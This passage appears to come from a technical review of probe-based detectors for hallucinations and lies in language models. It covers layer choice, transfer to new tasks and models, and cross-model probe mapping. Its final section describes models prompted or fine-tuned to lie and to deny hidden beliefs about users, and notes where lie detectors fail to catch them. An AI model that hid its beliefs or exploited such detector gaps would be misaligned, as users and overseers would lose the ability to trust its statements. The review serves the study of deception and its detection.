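TaT's advantage over the probe seems to depend on the test data. When Damirchi and colleagues tested Llama on new questions from the training dataset, TaT was only 2.1 points better than the probe on average over the eight training sets, and worse on three. On other datasets, its average lead was 5.7 points. Trajectories may therefore be more useful on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. The choice of baseline could matter just as much, since an average of probes over all layers might narrow the gap. Nobody has reported such an average on TaT's tasks.

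### Trajectories of lens scores

A trajectory of logit-lens readings is much smaller than one of hidden states. *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (Lee and Yoshinaga, 2026) asks a model whether a statement is true or false and applies the logit lens at every layer. It records the scores of six words ("True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect"), averaging over different spellings of each. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives at most 6 × 32 = 192 numbers, compared with 4,096 for one hidden state.

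They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements, held out one topic at a time for testing, and trained the same small neural network on both kinds of input. The table shows the accuracy, with the hidden-state results taken from the layer that did best.

| Model | Model's own answer | Best hidden state | Lens trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
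| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

The trajectory detector scores within two points of the hidden-state detector in every model but beats it only in Llama-3.1-8B, by a margin that could easily be chance. The trajectory therefore compresses the truth signal well but adds nothing noticeable to it. In the larger models, neither detector does much better than asking the model.

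The trajectories are easier to interpret than hidden states. Lee and Yoshinaga found that the scores of words such as "True" tend to rise in earlier layers than those of words such as "False", whatever the final answer. When the model judged a statement wrongly, the two groups' scores stayed closer together and those of the losing group varied more. They interpret this as hesitation, which would make the method better at detecting uncertain mistakes than confident ones.

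*TriLens* (2026) uses the entropy of lens predictions instead of the scores of chosen words. It applies the lens to the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream at each layer, which gives 96 numbers for a 32-layer model. Across three models and four benchmarks, its AUROC averaged 12.1 points higher than that of ICR Probe, a detector that tracks how hidden states change across layers. All three entropies helped, but measures of how much they differed within a layer were redundant. This comparison covers only one way of tracking change, and ICR Probe can be a weak baseline. When Lee and colleagues adapted it to supplied text, for which it wasn't designed, its average AUROC was only 0.578, compared with 0.941 for a plain probe on the middle layer.

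## Do the results carry over to new tasks and new models?

Most studies of truth detectors train and test on the same kind of text, in the same model. People who use a detector will apply it to questions unlike those in its training data, and they may want to switch to a newer model. Damirchi and colleagues' trajectory classifier outperformed a single-layer probe by a wider margin on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, so full-depth methods might have their greatest advantage on unfamiliar data.

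### One direction for each task?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) studied answer correctness on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Three models answered the questions, and another language model judged the answers. For each dataset, Azizian and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer, then tested it on the other six.

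Probes trained on any of the three most similar datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) also worked on the other two. The biology and arithmetic probes mostly failed outside their own subject. Most pairs of probes had weight vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes. When a penalty forced each probe to use only a few entries of the hidden state, most pairs shared fewer than 15% of those entries.

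"Orthogonal" overstates this result. The hidden states of the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, have 3,584 entries, and in that many dimensions a cosine of 0.4 indicates a real overlap. The cosine also explained only 35% of the variation in how much a probe's performance dropped on a new dataset. All the probes read either the last layer or the layer three quarters of the way through the network. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the layer, so probes on middle layers might have done better.

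Other models and datasets give even lower cosines. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

### From supplied text to the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in the three datasets they used to test LayerMix. The cosine between two datasets' mean shifts averaged 0.12. When they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the cosine between the halves' mean shifts was 0.85. They conclude that the direction depends on the type of hallucination rather than on dataset quirks such as formatting.

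The split can't establish this, because both halves of TruthfulQA share the same format and the same style of wrong answer. A probe that detected only that style would also find similar directions in both halves and a different one elsewhere.

The low cosines do correspond to poor transfer. Lee and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-7B on one dataset and adapted it with 500 labelled examples from another. Its AUROC averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset.

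A direction can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model writes the answers. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues took the mean-shift direction from TruthfulQA's supplied answers and applied it to 817 answers the model had written. The best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on the supplied answers. On the model's own answers, the direction had an AUROC of 0.477, about one standard error below chance. The cosine similarity between the directions for supplied and generated answers was −0.095.

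This result comes from one model and one dataset, but it matters when comparing single layers with combinations of layers. Much of the evidence that combinations barely improve on the best single layer comes from answers supplied to the model, and we can't assume that either kind of detector works as well on text the model writes itself.

Bao and colleagues had more success applying a probe trained on supplied statements to generated answers. They trained the probe on simple factual statements, then used it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were right. From these figures, we can calculate that it accepted 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so it did clearly better than chance but missed most errors.

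### Training on many tasks at once

If a probe learns some quirks of each dataset, training on many datasets should help, because only what the datasets have in common is useful for all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* with 49 datasets. They trained on 41 and tested on the other eight, which cover three kinds of task missing from the training data: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. The table shows the accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat.

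| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the eight datasets | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA did much worse on new tasks than asking the model, but a probe trained on 41 datasets did better than asking. The variety of the training data mattered far more than the amount, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

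Liu and colleagues combine layers by training a separate probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, keeping the one or two best heads for each training dataset, and joining their outputs. These outputs beat hidden states by at least three points, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using several layers.

Two things make the 70% score harder to interpret. GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, so a probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's style and rely on it in new tasks too. Adding the test datasets' own training examples also raised the logistic probe's score to 79.1%, so the probe hadn't learned everything it needed from the 41 datasets alone.

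Azizian and colleagues tested fewer tasks and got a more negative result. Probes trained on six of their datasets did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh. A more flexible detector, which switched among 16 small neural networks depending on the hidden state, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. But when the training data included all seven datasets, a single linear probe did almost as well as seven separate probes, each trained on one dataset.

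A probe can work on every training task even if the tasks share no truth direction, so that last result doesn't show that they share one. Suppose hidden states have three entries, and truth affects only the first entry in geography, only the second in biology and only the third in chemistry. A probe trained on geography and biology could learn the direction (1, 1, 0), which classifies statements in both subjects perfectly but does no better than guessing on chemistry.

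Azizian and colleagues think something like this is happening. They added the weights of the seven separate probes together, and the summed probe did about as well as a jointly trained one. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another, but only directions that partly oppose each other interfere. Seven identical directions would also add up without interfering, so the test doesn't distinguish separate directions from a shared one.

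### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model's hidden states contain some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and others in between. On their account, training a probe on a single domain yields a mixture of these directions.

They tested this on five types of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

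| Type | Example of a true statement or an honest act |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But they failed on two further kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another one. In the second, called "expectation-inverted", the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

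The labels explain part of the second failure. A probe that tracked factual truth would rank the expectation-inverted statements in reverse, with an AUROC near 0. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the prompt also weakens or moves the factual signal.

A probe trained on all domains together did about as well in each domain as the best specialised probe. This alone doesn't prove that a general direction exists, as the geography and biology example shows. Ying and colleagues have a stronger argument. They removed the jointly trained direction from the hidden states, trained another probe, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions, each accurate in every domain.

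This would be impossible in the toy example. Once (1, 1, 0) is removed, any remaining direction's weights on the first two entries must add up to zero, so a direction that ranks geography correctly ranks biology in reverse. Five successful directions therefore rule out the possibility that each domain has only one private direction, though each could still have several.

Other directions worked in only one domain, and adding these to the hidden states raised the model's confidence in correct answers. Adding the general direction made the model slightly worse. The direction that carries over best may therefore have little to do with how the model chooses its answers.

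### Why the ordinary cosine can mislead

Ying and colleagues found that they could predict transfer almost perfectly with a modified cosine:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weight vectors of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. The measure gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot.

The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the two entries of the hidden states are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the modified cosine is (9 − 1) / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. The two probes give similar scores because the first entry dominates both. Near-zero cosines, like those between Lee and colleagues' datasets, therefore don't prove by themselves that two probes detect different things.

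Across pairs of datasets, the modified cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. But aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the modified cosine is the correlation between those scores. The test dataset's own probe is nearly perfect on that data, so its scores closely follow the labels, and any probe whose scores correlate with its scores will have a high AUROC. The modified cosine is therefore mostly another measure of how well a probe transfers, and doesn't explain why it transfers.

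### Do truth directions carry over better in more capable models?

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and found that the probes worked on negated ones more often in more capable models. Capability therefore seems to help with at least one kind of transfer.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could produce such transfer. It trains a classifier on the words of one dataset, without any hidden states, and tests it on another. After training on sentences of the form "x is larger than y", this classifier got every "smaller than" sentence wrong, presumably because a large first number makes a "larger than" sentence true and a "smaller than" sentence false. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe, trained and tested on the same datasets, was right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. The larger model's probe largely avoids the misleading cue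 but does little better than guessing.

Bao and colleagues found that their statement probes also carried over to multiple-choice exams, questions about a passage, and summaries. On the exam questions, the probes had a higher AUROC than probes trained on those questions. Simple, clean statements may therefore be better training data than harder questions, some of which the model can't answer. All of these tests used Llama-3.1-8B, so they don't show whether this transfer is better in more capable models.

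### Full-depth detectors on new tasks

Few studies directly compare single-layer and full-depth detectors on tasks they weren't trained on. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports that its detector, which tracks how each layer updates the hidden state, had an AUROC of at least 0.66 on new datasets. On these datasets, it outperformed two single-layer detectors, including the Azaria and Mitchell probe.

CLAP (in four of five models) and Truth as a Trajectory also did better on average than single-layer probes on new data. These results all favour using the full depth, but the methods' developers ran the studies, and the full-depth detectors were also more flexible classifiers. None of the studies compared its method on new tasks with a plain average of single-layer probes.

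Reading more layers doesn't guarantee transfer. Azizian and colleagues cite an earlier detector that used all of a model's hidden states and did much worse on new data. If every layer's probe learns the same quirk of the training set, combining the layers won't remove it.

When a probe works poorly on a new task, adjusting its cut-off can make it accept fewer wrong answers, but it may also reject many right ones. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% on average, and far more on some tasks. The strictest adjustment method lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of right answers.

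### What it means to carry over to a new model

A claim that a detector "generalises across models" can mean several things:

| Claim | What the researcher does with the new model |
|---|---|
| The recipe carries over | Repeats the whole procedure, with new labels and new training |
| The depth carries over | Trains a new probe at the same fraction of the depth, without a layer sweep |
| The trained detector carries over | Applies the existing probe to the new model's hidden states, usually after a mapping |

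Nearly all the evidence from full-depth methods supports only the first row. Lee and colleagues tested LayerMix on 25 models, from Qwen2-0.5B (AUROC 0.867 on TruthfulQA) to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (0.979), but they reselected the layers and retrained the probes for each model. HalluTracer, CLAP and Truth as a Trajectory also need retraining for every model. TRACE needs no training and used the same settings for 15 models. However, it searches for a new decisive layer on each question, and on one question those layers ranged from 3 to 31.

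The training procedure is still useful for new tasks and models. If a researcher has labelled data and access to the hidden states, retraining takes little time. Lee and colleagues estimate about 35 seconds for LayerMix once the hidden states are available.

### The same relative depth

Lee and colleagues' best layers allow a simple test of whether depth carries over:

| Model | Layers in the model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogues | FaithDial | Best depth |
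|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 38–44% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 44–50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 64% |

On TruthfulQA, the best layers are 14, 16 and 18, which are at 44%, 50% and 64% of their models' depth. Converting layer numbers to fractions of depth makes the disagreement between models worse here. For example, using Llama's 44% for Qwen would give layer 12, which is six layers too early.

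The exact position of the peak matters less if the curve is flat around it. Always using the middle layer lowers the AUROC of Lee and colleagues' probes by only about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.02 at three quarters of the depth and 0.04 at a quarter, so the middle layer is a reasonable default.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report an even smaller loss. Before running their experiments, they picked a depth of 44% for three models: layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Averaged over three concepts, the AUROC at that depth was within 0.004 of the AUROC at the best layer they tested in every model.

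The three concepts were truthfulness, sentiment, and whether the model can answer a question, so an average could hide a larger loss on truthfulness. The comparison also covered only ten depths and could have missed a slightly better layer. Even so, the result suggests that a fixed relative depth often works well enough for a new probe, although it doesn't predict where the best layer is.

### Moving a trained probe to another model

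Two models can represent the same information in different coordinates. Entry 7 of Llama's hidden state has no special relation to entry 7 of Qwen's, and the hidden states may differ in length. A probe trained on one model is therefore not useful on another unless we know how their hidden states correspond.

Sadeghi and Becker estimate this correspondence by running both models on the same neutral text, which has no truth labels. They use regression to predict the hidden state of model A, which has the probe, from the hidden state of model B, which doesn't:

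h_A ≈ M h_B + c

If w is A's probe, its score on the predicted hidden state is:

w · (M h_B + c) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · c

So Mᵀw is a probe that applies directly to B's hidden state, and w · c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose A's probe reads only the first entry of A's hidden state, and the regression estimates this entry as twice B's second entry minus B's third. The new probe then has the weights (0, 2, −1).

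They measured what share of the above-chance AUROC survives:

share = (AUROC of the mapped probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

If B's own probe scores 0.80 and the mapped probe scores 0.75, the mapped probe keeps 0.25/0.30 = 83% of the score above 0.50. Probes mapped between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models kept 81% to 91%. This is good evidence that unrelated models represent some of the same information in a way that a linear map can recover.

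The test was somewhat favourable to the probe, because Sadeghi and Becker used labels from the target model to choose how strongly the probe corrects for covariance. For truthfulness, the training and test questions also both came from TruthfulQA, so the probe had to work in a new model but not on a new task.

Directions for changing a model's behaviour carried over less well. In 11 of 12 cases, the mapped mean difference lost a larger share of its effect on the model's output than the mapped probe lost of its AUROC. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found a similar contrast for concepts other than truth. Probes transferred between two small models with little loss, while directions for changing the language of a response worked for some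 languages and failed for others.

Each of these mapped probes reads a single layer. Moving a full-depth detector to another model in the same way would require a map for every layer it uses, and a rule for matching layers when the models differ in depth (for example, 32 layers and 48).

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains one detector on models from two families and tests it on a third. In a preliminary experiment, a classifier trained on one model's hidden states had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.52 on another's, probably because it had no information about how the two models' coordinates correspond.

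They then tried features based on how the tokens of an answer relate to one another. The relation between tokens s and t at one layer is:

R(s, t) = e^(−|s − t|/τ) × |h_s − h_t|

The first factor gives more weight to neighbouring tokens, and τ controls how quickly that weight falls as tokens get farther apart. The second factor is the distance between the two tokens' hidden states, which stays the same if we rotate the coordinates. Deng and colleagues use these relations as weights to average the hidden states. The same kind of classifier then reached 0.62 to 0.67 on new models. The averages still consist of hidden states, so they depend on each model's coordinates.

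Relations that span layers, tokens and parts of the hidden state together did better than relations between tokens alone. This is the most direct evidence that using several layers helps a detector work on a new model. CHORD builds on this by learning the relations instead of fixing them in advance, and it outperformed existing detectors on models from unseen families. But in the preliminary experiment, the fixed relations only approached the score of semantic entropy, about 0.75. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, and it needs no training or hidden states.

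### Versions of the same model

A mapping may be unnecessary when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because fine-tuning starts from the same weights and usually changes them only slightly. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied truth probes from the base version of Mistral-7B directly to its instruction-tuned version. The base model's probes were 95.8% accurate on statements about cities, compared with 95.9% for probes trained on the tuned version. On Spanish translations, the base model's probes were more accurate than the tuned version's, at 88.8% compared with 84.1%.

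This stability doesn't extend to every kind of falsehood. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual truth and tested them on sycophantic lies, separately in the base and chat versions of each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base version and 0.59 for the chat version. Chat training seems to leave the representation of factual truth largely unchanged while moving the representation of sycophancy away from it.

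### One model reads another's text

A researcher can also leave a probe on its original model and have that model read text written by other models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this with five models. Detection scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score when a model read its own text.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that the size of the model reading an answer mattered more than whether that model had written it. Small readers did worse on answers from stronger models. Using a separate reader works even when the writer's hidden states are private, but it can only detect statements that the reader represents as false, so it can't show whether the writer was lying.

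### Lie detection in 31 models

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, is the broadest test across models. It evaluates four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two of the detectors are single-layer probes. The Apollo probe reads the model's reply, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads the token where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is another language model that judges the reply and the written reasoning behind it.

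For the main comparison, Cooney and colleagues prompted models to lie about trivia, keeping only questions that each model could answer correctly when it had no reason to lie. All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between general capability and accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71. Since the researchers retrained the detectors for each model, this supports the claim that the training method carries over to new models, and even works better on more capable ones.

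The researchers then trained models to lie, producing 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B with hidden behaviours. One version, for example, treats the user as female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers discarded any response from these models whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked that some of the models acted on their beliefs in new situations.

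The table shows the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
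| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues retrained the detectors for each of the 13 models, so these failures don't come from applying an old probe to a changed model. Part of the drop comes from the cut-off, which they set so that only 1% of ordinary replies would count as lies. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but it still ranks most lies above most honest replies (AUROC 0.75).

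The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. The Apollo probe did poorly even when the researchers prompted a model, instead of training it, to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so it apparently doesn't transfer to that kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompt, so the training probably caused its later drop. The judge that read the models' reasoning did best on the lies the models were trained to tell, at 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had selected for reasoning that reveals the belief.

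The finding that detectors improve as models become more capable covers only prompted lies. The trained liars all come from two closely related models, so it is unknown whether detectors also get better at catching trained lies as models improve.

Cooney and colleagues suggest multi-layer probes as one way forward. Even after extensive tuning, their best single-layer probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1. Probing more layers would help if training has hidden the signal at only some depths, but much less if probes at every layer make the same mistake. Moustafa and colleagues found the same mistake at both depths they tested when a model denied having hazardous knowledge.
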